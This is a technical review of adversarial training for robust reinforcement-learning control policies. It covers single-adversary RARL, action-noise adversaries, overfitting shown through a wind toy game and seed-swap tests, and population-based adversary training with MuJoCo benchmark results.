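# Training reinforcement learning policies against populations of disturbance adversaries

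## Background: training a policy against one learned adversary

Adversarial training aims to make a learned control policy robust, so that it still works when the real floor is slipperier, or the real robot heavier, than in the simulator where it trained. While the policy practises its task, a second learned policy, the adversary, pushes the simulated system or corrupts the commands sent to it. The adversary earns more reward the worse the first policy does. Researchers began with a single adversary. Some have since moved to a population of adversaries and draw one for each practice run, but they reuse nearly all of the single-adversary method.

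### Policies, rewards and the walking tasks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each tick of the simulator, called an environment step, the agent reads the state s, which for a legged robot means joint angles and velocities, and outputs an action a, which drives the motors. The simulator then computes the next state and a numerical reward r. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into a probability for each possible action. Here it is always a neural network with weights θ. A rollout is one episode, from the starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out. Training searches for the weights that maximize the expected discounted reward, E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

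Training on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so most training happens in simulation, which imitates the world imperfectly. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) call the resulting difference between an agent's performance in the simulator and in the world the "reality gap".

The usual way to improve a policy is a policy-gradient update. The algorithm runs a batch of rollouts, estimates whether each action did better or worse than the policy's average from that state, and shifts the weights to make the better actions more likely. Too big a shift from one batch can ruin a working policy, so trust region policy optimization (TRPO) puts a hard limit on how far the action probabilities may move in a single update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017)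 introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has a similar effect but is simpler to compute. Once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, further change in that direction no longer increases the objective.

Most of the experiments use a few robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. Hopper is a torso on a single leg, with four rigid links and three motors. Half-Cheetah has two legs, eight links and six motors, and Walker2d is an upright biped with seven links and six motors. All three move in a vertical plane. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. Each robot earns reward mainly for travelling forward, and a good policy collects several thousand points per rollout.

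### The objective and one cycle of training

The standard single-adversary method comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017). It builds on the idea from robust control theory that an error in the simulator acts on the robot like an extra force. For instance, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles a force at the foot against the direction of motion. A designer can't list every such error in advance, and randomly sampled forces would seldom include the ones that matter, so Pinto and colleagues trained a network to find those forces.

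Write θ for the agent's weights, φ for the adversary's weights, and ā for the adversary's action. The objective is

max over θ, min over φ, of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, āₜ) ]

For any given agent, the minimum over φ is the reward it receives under the most damaging adversary, and the maximum over θ selects the agent whose worst-case reward is highest. The adversary's reward is −r at every step, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

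Nobody can compute that inner minimum exactly for neural networks, so RARL alternates between training the agent and training the adversary. Both networks read the same state at each step and act at the same moment. In the first half of a cycle, the adversary's weights stay frozen and TRPO updates the agent after each batch of rollouts. There may be several of these updates before the roles switch. In the second half, the agent's weights stay frozen and TRPO updates the adversary on fresh rollouts, using the same rewards with the sign flipped. Pinto and colleagues ran 500 iterations on the walking tasks.

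The update schedule varies between research groups. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) updated the agent and adversary from the same batch of rollouts. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) tried between 2 and 20 agent updates for each adversary update. When they gave the adversary more updates than the agent, performance dropped. They could not tell whether the agent had too little training or the stronger adversary had pushed it into a poor solution.

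The adversary has to keep learning because, as Pinto and colleagues warned in 2017, an agent facing a fixed adversary could overfit to that adversary's actions.

The adversary also needs a cap on its strength. If the cap is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, and if it is too high, the agent can never do the task and has nothing to learn from. This is still a problem. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the states that a simulated walker visited during RARL training and found many of them near collapse, with the torso low and the speed close to zero. Their remedy lowers the adversary's reward whenever the walker is already close to falling, so the adversary gains more reward by attacking a stable robot than a toppling one. The game is then no longer strictly zero-sum.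 To test the remedy, they froze each finished agent and trained an adversary against it. On the walker task their agent scored about 300 and the RARL agent about 258, but with a standard deviation near 50 across only five random seeds, the gap is suggestive at best.

### Forces and action noise

What the adversary's action ā does to the robot is a design choice, and two designs dominate the work on disturbances.

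In Pinto and colleagues' design, the disturbance is a force on chosen parts of the body. Their Hopper adversary pushes on the foot, their Walker2d adversary on both feet, and their Half-Cheetah adversary on both feet and the torso. The designer picks these points by hand, and so can aim the adversary at known weak spots and give it powers that the agent lacks. The learned attacks can be subtle. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel rather than against it when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, because the cart then had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. Against Hopper, it pushed horizontally while the robot was in the air and countered gravity during ground contact, which reduced the foot's grip. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of force adversary in 2026, with slightly different contact points.

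Tessler and colleagues let the adversary tamper with the agent's commands instead. In their version the motors receive

(1 − α)·a + α·ā

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the adversary's strength. At α = 0.1 the motors get nine tenths of what the agent asked for plus one tenth of what the adversary chose. Vinitsky and colleagues changed this to a simple sum, so the reward becomes r(s, a + α·ā) and the agent's own command keeps its full size. They limited the agent's part to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's part to between −0.25 and 0.25, and they applied the two limits separately. The detail matters. If the limit applied to the sum, an agent that always commanded the maximum would make any push in the same direction vanish.

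Action noise is convenient because, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) points out, it needs no access to the simulator's internals, and the designer sets one number instead of choosing body parts. But the adversary can only do what the robot's own motors could do, so it can't imitate many changes in mass or friction. Vinitsky and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiments.

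Tessler and colleagues also studied a variant in which the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. They compared this variant to a sudden shove and the blended version to a constant pull, such as extra weight. On Hopper, the replacement variant behaved predictably, with the best results for α between 0.1 and 0.15. With the blended version, small changes in the training settings could change the outcome radically. In most of their tasks, both variants beat ordinary training even with no disturbance at test time, but the replacement variant did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole. Vinitsky and colleagues extended the blended version, in its simple-sum form, to populations of adversaries.

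Other adversaries corrupt what the agent observes. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) lists a separate literature on those attacks.

### Pure strategies, mixed strategies and equilibrium

Game theory provides terms for describing the goal of this kind of training. A small game, adapted from a proof by Tessler and colleagues, introduces them. The agent and the adversary each pick +1 or −1, and the agent's reward is the square of the blended action with α = 0.25. If the two picks match, the blend is 1 or −1 and the reward is 1. If they differ, the blend is 0.5 or −0.5 and the reward is 0.25.

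| Agent's reward | Adversary picks +1 | Adversary picks −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks +1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Agent picks −1 | 0.25 | 1 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If the adversary always picks +1, the agent's best response is also +1, but the adversary's best response to an agent that always picks +1 is −1. Always making the same pick is a pure strategy, and every pure strategy guarantees the agent only 0.25, since the adversary can pick the opposite. If the two sides take turns switching to their pure best responses, they never settle, because the agent always switches to match the adversary and the adversary then switches to the opposite pick.

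A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies, from which the player draws one policy and then follows it. If the agent chooses between +1 and −1 by tossing a fair coin, its expected reward is 0.625 whatever the adversary picks. If the adversary also tosses a fair coin, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

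Exploitability is the amount by which a newly trained best response can reduce the agent's reward. An agent that has learned to pick +1 against an adversary that also picks +1 earns a perfect score of 1, but a new adversary can reduce that to 0.25, so the agent's exploitability is 0.75. The coin-tossing agent has an exploitability of zero, even though it scores lower against the original adversary. For neural networks, one can only estimate exploitability. Training a new adversary against the frozen agent gives a lower bound, because that adversary may be weaker than a true best response.

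In Tessler and colleagues' original game, the players may pick any number from −1 to 1, and randomizing still helps the agent. For α up to 0.5, the best fixed action guarantees the agent (1 − 2α)², while a coin toss between the two extremes guarantees (1 − α)². At α = 0.25, these guarantees are 0.25 and about 0.56. The best agent in the blended action-noise game may therefore have to randomize. For the replacement variant, Tessler and colleagues proved that a deterministic policy is always enough.

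This training loop departs from the theory behind it. Pinto and colleagues justify their method with the minimax theorem, under which the order of max and min makes no difference at equilibrium. In general, the theorem requires players who can randomize. As Vinitsky and colleagues note, optimizing the objective above means searching for one network per player, whereas solving the full game means searching over distributions of networks. Most control policies add random noise to their actions, but they draw new noise at every step, which differs from choosing one of several policies at random and keeping it for a whole rollout. In a game that lasts a single step, the two are equivalent.

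### Domain randomization

The usual non-adversarial comparison is domain randomization. The designer names the simulator settings that might be wrong, gives each a range, and trains the agent across random draws from those ranges. With ξ for the settings and P for their distribution, the objective is

max over θ of E over ξ drawn from P of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the simulator runs with settings ξ. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments each rollout began with two random multipliers, one for the mass of the torso and one for friction. Both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 for Hopper. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and friction from 0.1 to 0.9.

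This objective rewards a good average and contains no minimum, so an agent can score well while doing badly in one part of the range. It also relies on the designer to guess the right settings and sensible ranges. But when the guess is good, the agent practises on the variation it will meet later, which an adversary limited to forces or action noise may be unable to produce.

### The 2017 result

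Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with plain TRPO on five tasks and trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. Without any disturbance at test time, RARL had the higher average reward across seeds on all four locomotion tasks. The rewards of the best single policy from each method are less one-sided:

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 | 1000 | none |
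| Half-Cheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +7% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −1% |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8% |

(The ± figures are one standard deviation. Swimmer is a three-link robot that moves through a viscous fluid.)

RARL's advantage was clearer in the robustness tests. When Pinto and colleagues changed the torso's mass or the friction after training, the TRPO policies lost reward quickly as the values moved away from those used in training, while the RARL policies lost less. On Hopper and Half-Cheetah, the RARL policies also did better under most combinations of the two changes. Pinto and colleagues then froze the policies and trained a new adversary against each one, and the RARL policies again kept more of their reward.

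That last test comes close to measuring exploitability, but it compared RARL agents with agents that had trained without an adversary. That is a fairly low bar, and the test doesn't show how much reward a strong new adversary could still take from a RARL agent. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues questioned the broader result too. They found that training with a single action-noise adversary gave no consistent gain in robustness over plain PPO, and they conjectured that the carefully chosen force locations in the 2017 experiments might explain the difference.

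## How a policy overfits to a single adversary

An agent that trains against one adversary practises only on the disturbances the adversary currently produces. It can earn a high reward by learning a specific counter to them that may be useless or even harmful against other disturbances. Schott and colleagues call this "robust overfitting". Pinto and colleagues expected a fixed adversary to cause it and hoped to avoid it by letting the adversary keep learning. Vinitsky and colleagues used an example about wind in 2020 to argue that continued learning may not be enough.

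### The wind example

A robot is learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back against it at every step. When the wind stops, the robot still pushes and may fall over. A wind from the south is worse because it adds to the robot's push.

For example, suppose the wind w is either +1 or −1, and the agent must choose a correction c without knowing w. The reward is −(w + c)², which is 0 when the correction cancels the wind and falls with the square of the remaining push.

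| Agent's correction | Wind +1 | Wind −1 | No wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = −1 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| c = +1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| c = 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent and the adversary take turns, and each trains until it stops improving. Against w = +1, the agent ends at c = −1 with the maximum reward of 0. The adversary then switches to w = −1, and the reward drops to −4. The agent moves to c = +1, the adversary switches back, and the cycle never ends. If training stops after one of the agent's turns, the logged reward is 0, but a new adversary can lower the saved policy's reward to −4.

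The cycle never settles because the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. At such an equilibrium, the max-min and min-max values would be equal, but here they differ. If the agent commits first, the wind takes whichever sign adds to c, so the agent receives −(1 + |c|)². Its best choice is c = 0, which gives a max-min value of −1. If the wind commits first, the agent cancels it and receives 0, which is the min-max value.

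They become equal once the adversary can randomize. Suppose it picks +1 with probability p, so that the average wind is m = 2p − 1. The agent's expected reward is then −(1 + 2cm + c²). Its best correction is c = −m, which gives it −(1 − m²). The adversary minimizes this reward at m = 0, leaving the agent with −1. At equilibrium, the wind is equally likely to come from either side and the agent makes no correction. The agent doesn't need to randomize here, unlike in the squared-action game adapted from Tessler and colleagues, because any spread in c lowers its expected reward.

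A method that solved the max-min problem would also arrive at c = 0, even with a single adversary, because c = 0 has the best worst case. The objective that Pinto and colleagues wrote down is therefore sound in this game. The fault is in the training procedure, which adjusts the correction to the one adversary's current behavior. Gradient training also brings c close to 0, provided that the wind switches to its most harmful direction after every small step by the agent. From c = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.05, the correction falls to 0.35, then to about 0.22, and stays within 0.1 of zero from the third step on.

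With neural networks, that would mean retraining the adversary almost completely after each agent update, which takes far too much computation. Training the adversary more isn't a reliable fix either, since performance dropped when Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the agent.

### Why random actions are not enough

Vinitsky and colleagues explain why adding some randomness to the adversary's actions doesn't solve this problem with the usual kinds of policy.

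A deterministic adversary always gives the same push in the same state. The agent can learn that the opposite push never comes in that state, even though the rules allow it.

Most adversaries in continuous control are Gaussian. The network outputs an average action and a spread, and the simulator draws a new action from that bell curve at every step. If the spread is small, the agent still learns a fixed correction, such as −0.9 against a wind that averages 0.9 and varies by 0.1. If the spread is large and the average is zero, the gusts come from both sides and mostly cancel out. Over 100 steps, independent gusts of typical size 1 add up to a net push of about 10, because a random sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. A steady wind of the same strength would add up to 100, but the agent never encounters one in training.

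The agent needs to practise against a wind that is strong and steady within each rollout but may come from either side. A population provides this because one adversary is drawn at random for each rollout. A single network might do the same if it received a random number at the start of each rollout and could produce a north wind for some numbers and a south wind for others. Vinitsky and colleagues raised this possibility but left open whether it would make the extra adversaries unnecessary. They were also unsure why populations help. Several adversaries might approximate the mixed equilibrium, or they might just make it more likely that at least one is strong.

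The agent in the example fixes one correction in advance, whereas a walking robot reads its state at every step and could notice that it is drifting south. The agents in the 2020 experiments saw only the current observation and their own previous action, so they had little chance to work out which adversary they were facing. An agent with a longer memory might do better than c = 0 by first estimating the wind and then correcting for it.

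### The seed-swap test

Of two training runs of the wind game with different random seeds, one might end with c = −1 and a wind of +1, and the other with c = +1 and a wind of −1. Each agent would score 0 against its own wind and −4 against the other run's wind, as in the first two rows of the table. The training curves would not show this weakness, because both would end at 0.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran this test on a simulated robot with action-noise adversaries. They trained agents and adversaries together from several random seeds, then ran every agent against the adversary from every seed for 20 rollouts each. The results form a square matrix. On the diagonal, each agent faces the adversary it trained with, and everywhere else it faces an adversary from another run.

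With one adversary per run, the agents scored high against their own adversaries (the diagonal) and very low against adversaries swapped in from other runs. The swapped adversaries had the same strength limit as the agent's own adversary and had not been trained to beat that agent. Vinitsky and colleagues concluded that training had found a poor local optimum of the max-min objective. They warned that the reward at the end of training is deceptive because it reflects performance only against the agent's own adversary.

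In 2026, Wu and colleagues plotted their agent's reward as it trained against its own steadily improving adversary, and took the rising curve as a sign of robustness. An agent overfitted to that adversary could produce the same curve. Their separate test, in which they trained new adversaries against the frozen agents, is much better evidence of robustness.

Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the swap with three adversaries per run, and these agents did about equally well whichever run the adversaries came from. But this may be only because the three adversaries were weaker. Both conditions used the same total number of environment steps, so each of the three received roughly a third of the training data that a lone adversary did, and undertrained adversaries are easy to withstand whichever run they come from.

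Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. They replied that agents trained against several adversaries also did better when the robot's mass and friction changed, a test that doesn't depend on the adversaries' strength. The reply has some force, but it's indirect. Action noise mostly can't imitate changes in mass and friction, so an agent could improve on them for reasons unrelated to the swap. For example, milder adversaries might have made it easier for the agent to learn a good gait. Running the three-adversary agents against the lone adversaries from the other condition would have been a more direct test, but the two matrices have no adversaries in common. Each square in the three-adversary matrix is also an average over three opponents, which could hide one that does serious damage.

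Failing a swap test is therefore more informative than passing one. An agent that collapses against adversaries that weren't trained against it has clearly overfitted, but an agent that survives them may still have a weakness that a new adversary trained against it could find. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, draw the same distinction between their own tests, which use newly trained adversaries, and the swaps of 2020.

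### Repeated attacks in two-player games

Overfitting to a training partner was known before 2020. Vinitsky and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Marc Lanctot and colleagues trained agents in pairs and found that the agents failed when they switched partners. The most direct evidence on adversaries comes from games between two simulated robots, in which the adversary controls the opposing robot and can't apply external forces to the agent.

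Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 87% of games, against 48% for the normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the attack depended on the runner seeing the blocker.

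Gleave and colleagues then tried to harden the runner by training it further against this blocker, whose weights stayed frozen. The blocker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But when they trained another blocker from scratch against the hardened runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. It used a different method, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. They saw some progress in this, since confusing the runner no longer worked.

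The hardened runner had also lost its ability to play well against the normal blocker. A second version retained much more of this ability, with the normal blocker winning 57% of games against it. It was trained against either the frozen adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game as in a population method, but the repeated attack still beat it. Two frozen opponents were evidently too few to cover what a new adversary could do.

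Czempin and Gleave explain such failures in terms of a local equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither side can improve with a small change, although a large change would help. Hardening may only move the agent to another local equilibrium, where it resists the old adversary but is vulnerable to a different one. An adversary trained from random weights is not confined to either equilibrium, so it can find the weakness.

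In the wind game, an adversary can get stuck if the wind may take any value between −1 and +1. Suppose w = +1 and the agent has reached c = −0.5, so its reward is −0.25. Switching to w = −1 would lower the reward to −2.25. But to get there in small steps, the adversary first has to weaken its wind, which raises the agent's reward until it reaches 0 at w = 0.5. An adversary that accepts only small improvements therefore stays at +1 while the agent moves on towards c = −1. This would explain why the seed-swap runs ended with high scores on the diagonal, whereas perfect best responses would have kept cycling.

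More rounds of adversarial training do not necessarily fix this overfitting. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all of the adversaries it had trained against. However, a new adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against the final one, and training this adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training KataGo. In those games, KataGo was searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

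The wind game can't fully explain this, because KataGo hadn't forgotten its earlier defences. Its training data still included games from all the previous rounds. But each defence covered too few variations of the attack. Nearly every attack was a version of the same trick, in which the adversary captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, and changing the shape of the stones inside the ring was enough to make the trick work again. Human players find those variations about equally easy to defend against. An agent can evidently overfit to a whole series of adversaries if they are too similar.

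In a wind farm experiment, however, training against only the latest adversary gave a better controller than training against a pool of all the earlier ones. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained controllers to steer two turbines while an adversary falsified the sensor readings. In its worst case, the best controller from the latest-only method produced about 8% more power than turbines without steering, while other controllers in the comparison lost as much as 39%.

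This is a counterexample to the idea that more opponents always help, but how Quick and colleagues chose the controller matters. From all the training rounds, they picked the controller with the best average score against all the adversaries from the same method. Training was unstable, and some controllers lost the ability to run the farm with accurate sensors before later ones regained it. Similarly, an agent in the wind game passes through c = 0 each time it moves from −1 to +1. A designer who saved and tested every version could pick the one at c = 0, but the final version would usually be a poor choice. The experiment also used only two turbines, a narrow range of wind conditions and five test episodes per pairing, so it's hard to know how far the result extends.

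All of these opponents have more freedom than a disturbance adversary. Czempin and Gleave think two-player games probably allow a wider variety of attacks than bounded noise on a robot's actions. So the win rates are weak evidence of how badly a walking robot will do against a new disturbance, though the same kind of failure did appear in the seed-swap test on walking robots.

### The disagreement with the 2017 results

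Pinto and colleagues got good results with a single adversary, which needs explaining if a single adversary leads to overfitting. Vinitsky and colleagues got mixed results. On Hopper, a single adversary lowered the average reward by 7% across a grid of mass and friction values, but nearly doubled the average reward in separate tests with high friction on some body parts and low friction on others. On Half-Cheetah, it made a difference of about 1% either way.

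The conjecture that hand-picked force points explain the difference is plausible, especially for friction. Training against a horizontal force on Hopper's foot is close to practising for the later friction test, whereas training with noise added to the motor commands is not. If the conjecture is right, some of the benefit that seemed in the 2017 results to come from adversarial training in general came from the designer's choice to apply the force at the foot.

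But the two experiments also used different learning algorithms and update schedules, and judging by the wind game, the schedule could matter a good deal. A misreading of the older method is a less likely explanation, because Vinitsky and colleagues thank Pinto for help in reproducing it. To settle the question, someone would have to run both kinds of adversary with the same algorithm, schedule and tests.

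Later work with single adversaries still relies on hand-tuning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) sets the type and size of the adversary's forces separately for each task, making them strong enough to produce robustness but not too strong for the agent to learn from. *UACER* (2025) follows the same set-up and caps the force in each environment to keep the agent's policy from collapsing. This suggests that single-adversary training depends on careful design, which fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because both papers adjust the strength of the adversary's forces, and that would matter even if the choice of body parts did not.

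The 2017 and 2020 findings can both be right. The 2017 agents were compared only with agents trained without an adversary, and an overfitted agent may well outperform those. Training against even one adversary could teach a robot a steadier gait, which would help on a slippery floor, but the robot could still fail against an adversary trained from a different seed.

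## Sampling uniformly from a population trained alongside the agent

Vinitsky and colleagues' 2020 method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), trains several adversaries alongside the agent and draws one at random for each rollout.

### The training loop

RAP starts with one agent network and n adversary networks, each with its own random weights. In the main experiments n was three or five. One iteration of training goes like this:

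1. At the start of each rollout, the program picks one adversary, with the same probability for all n.
2. The agent and that adversary act together until the robot falls or 1,000 steps have passed.
3. The program records the rollout twice, with rewards r for the agent and rewards −r for the adversary.
4. Once the batch holds about 100,000 environment steps, PPO updates the agent on all of the rollouts and each adversary only on the rollouts in which it took part.

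Vinitsky and colleagues trained for 700 iterations, or about 70 million environment steps, for every population size. If every rollout lasts the full 1,000 steps, a batch holds 100 rollouts. The agent learns from all of them regardless of population size. A single adversary does too, but with five adversaries, each learns from only about 20.

The limits on the agent's and the adversaries' actions are the same as in the single-adversary runs. Each adversary's reward doesn't depend on what the others do and includes no bonus for being different from them. The adversaries differ only because of their random starting weights and the randomness of the rollouts each one learns from. Vinitsky and colleagues expected this to be enough. They expected all the adversaries to converge on the same weakness if the robot had only one, and to spread out if it had several, because when the agent learned to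 resist one adversary, another could exploit a different weakness.

### Why perfect adversaries would make the population useless

Write R(θ, φ) for the expected discounted reward of agent θ against adversary φ. Since each adversary is equally likely, the RAP objective is

max over θ, min over φ₁, …, φₙ, of (1/n) Σᵢ R(θ, φᵢ)

For a given agent, each φᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so each adversary can minimize its own term without affecting the others. All of them choose from the same set of possible networks, so they all reach the same minimum:

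min over φ₁, …, φₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ R(θ, φᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over φᵢ of R(θ, φᵢ) = min over φ of R(θ, φ)

The right-hand side is the inner part of the single-adversary objective. If the minimization were exact, every adversary would become the same worst case (or one of several equally bad ones), and the best agent would not depend on the number of adversaries. Any benefit of using a population must therefore come from training, in which the adversaries do not reach the minimum.

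Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, proved a matching result for a slightly different objective, in which the agent faces the worst member of the population and not a random one. Their Lemma 3 states that, for any agent and any population size m,

min over φ of R(θ, φ) = min over φ₁, …, φₘ of [ min over i of R(θ, φᵢ) ]

The proof shows that the two sides are equal. The right-hand side can't be lower than the left, because the population's worst member is one of the allowed adversaries. It can't be higher either, because the population can include the worst allowed adversary. Dong and colleagues concluded that extra adversaries help with the search for a solution but don't change the solution itself, as the algebra for RAP also implies.

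This argument depends on the order of max and min. In a shorter workshop version of their paper, Vinitsky and colleagues put the minimum over the adversaries before the maximum over the agent. The agent then responds to the whole population, and the objective no longer reduces to the single-adversary objective, because n equally likely adversaries form a mixed strategy, while a single adversary is a pure strategy.

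The wind game, with reward −(w + c)², shows the difference. Against a single wind, the agent earns a reward of 0. Two opposite winds of strength 1 reproduce the equilibrium, with c = 0 and a reward of −1. Three winds at full strength can't cancel out exactly. If two are +1 and one is −1, the best correction is the negative of their average, c = −1/3. In the worst case, that correction earns about −1.8, which is worse than the −1 of an agent that makes no correction but much better than the −4 of an agent overfitted to one wind.

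Actual training follows neither order, since all the networks take small steps at the same time. A population can still help. Suppose three adversaries start with weak winds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all from the same side, and the agent adapts to their average with c = −0.2. The remaining pushes are −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The third adversary can now do more damage by blowing harder, while the first can do more by weakening its wind and then reversing it, so the population begins to split even though no adversary is rewarded for being different. The split isn't guaranteed. If all three winds reach full strength before the agent adapts, the agent moves toward c = −1, no small change helps any of the adversaries, and the three behave like a single adversary.

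The split also depends on imperfect adversaries. Against c = −1/3, the most harmful wind is −1, so two perfect adversaries at +1 would immediately switch sides and the population would collapse. Adversaries that learn by small steps stay at +1, caught in the same trap that lets an agent overfit to a single adversary. When several adversaries are stuck on different sides, this trap keeps the agent near the middle.

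### Candidate explanations

The wind game is a toy example, and Vinitsky and colleagues had no theory of why populations help real control policies. They suggested that several adversaries approximate a mixed equilibrium, which is roughly what happens in the game. Their alternative explanation, that a larger population is more likely to contain a strong adversary, is somewhat persuasive. If each adversary independently has a one in five chance of finding a serious weakness, at least one of five will find it about 67% of the time. But with uniform sampling, the agent meets that adversary in only a fifth of its rollouts, and each adversary gets a fifth of the training that a single one would.

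Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had described geometric conditions under which training against many opponents in competitive games produces steady improvement. Vinitsky and colleagues also pointed to this work, but left open whether disturbance games meet those conditions.

Dong and colleagues added their own explanation, which they call over-pessimism. If the designer gives the adversaries too much power, the worst one may produce situations that would never arise in reality, and an agent that trains only on those will be too cautious. RAP dilutes the worst adversary by averaging over all of them. Dong and colleagues think this dilution is part of the reason RAP works, but also that it neglects the worst case. Like the wind example, this explanation holds only if the adversaries are imperfect, because averaging over n copies of the same worst-case adversary would not dilute it.

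The same group, Dong, Hsu and colleagues, returned to the problem in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (2025). They distinguish over-pessimism from over-optimism, trace the over-optimism to the difficulty of the worst-case optimization, and observe that the two do not cancel out. Their method searches for the worst distribution over adversaries instead of the worst single adversary, and it trains the agent to raise the lower quantile of its rewards, so that bad rollouts count for more than they do in an average. The collapse argument applies to distributions as well, because the worst distribution, if unrestricted, would put all its weight on the worst adversary. Any gain over a single adversary must therefore come from how such a method restricts the distribution or how it searches.

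### The 2020 benchmark

Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. For each robot they trained agents with 0, 1, 3 and 5 adversaries, and another agent with domain randomization.

Because the reward at the end of training is a poor guide to robustness, they chose learning rates and similar settings by scoring each candidate on a validation grid of torso masses and friction values. They then retrained the best candidate with ten random seeds. The domain randomization agent trained on the same ranges of mass and friction as the grid, which should have given it a large advantage in that validation.

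The final evaluation consisted of eight holdout tests per robot. In each test, some parts of the robot (and in some tests the floor) got the highest friction value from the validation range and everything else got the lowest. None of the agents had trained on such mixtures. The mean rewards were:

| Robot and test set | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomization |
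|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, holdout | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| Half-Cheetah, holdout | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, holdout | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

In every row, the better of the two populations beat the single adversary. On the holdout tests, it scored 75% higher for Hopper, 13% higher for Half-Cheetah and 2% higher for Ant. Domain randomization did best in all the Hopper and Ant rows but far worse than every other method on Half-Cheetah.

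As in the seed-swap test, the agents trained against several adversaries may have improved only because those adversaries were weaker. To check this, one could train a single adversary on a third of its rollouts, or lower its strength limit, and see whether the agent improves as much. The benchmark doesn't include such a condition.

### The individual tests

The averages hide a good deal of variation between tests. On Hopper and Ant, the eight holdout tests fall into two groups, with similar scores within each group. The next table gives each group's average, rounded to the nearest ten.

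| Holdout tests | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, five tests | 420 | 1170 | 2190 | 2150 | 1610 |
| Hopper, the other three | 560 | 500 | 600 | 590 | 1680 |
| Ant, four easier tests | 5260 | 5560 | 5770 | 5680 | 6140 |
| Ant, four harder tests | 560 | 850 | 770 | 730 | 1090 |

Hopper's entire gain comes from five of the eight tests. In the other three, a population was hardly better than no adversary. Scores within each group are so close that the eight tests amount to about two separate pieces of evidence. Floor friction seems to partly explain the split between the groups. The floor had high friction in four of the five tests with a gain, and low friction in the fifth and in all three tests without one.

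On Hopper, the agent trained against three adversaries averaged 1598, close to the 1636 of the agent trained with domain randomization. But the domain randomization agent scored between 1560 and 1710 on every test, while the three-adversary agent scored above 2000 on five and about 600 on three. A designer who cares about the worst case, which adversarial training is meant to improve, would choose domain randomization here.

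The gain on the five good tests looks real. In a typical test, the agents with three adversaries scored 2210 ± 630 and those with one scored 1170 ± 570 (± standard deviation). If most of that spread is between the ten seeds, the gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

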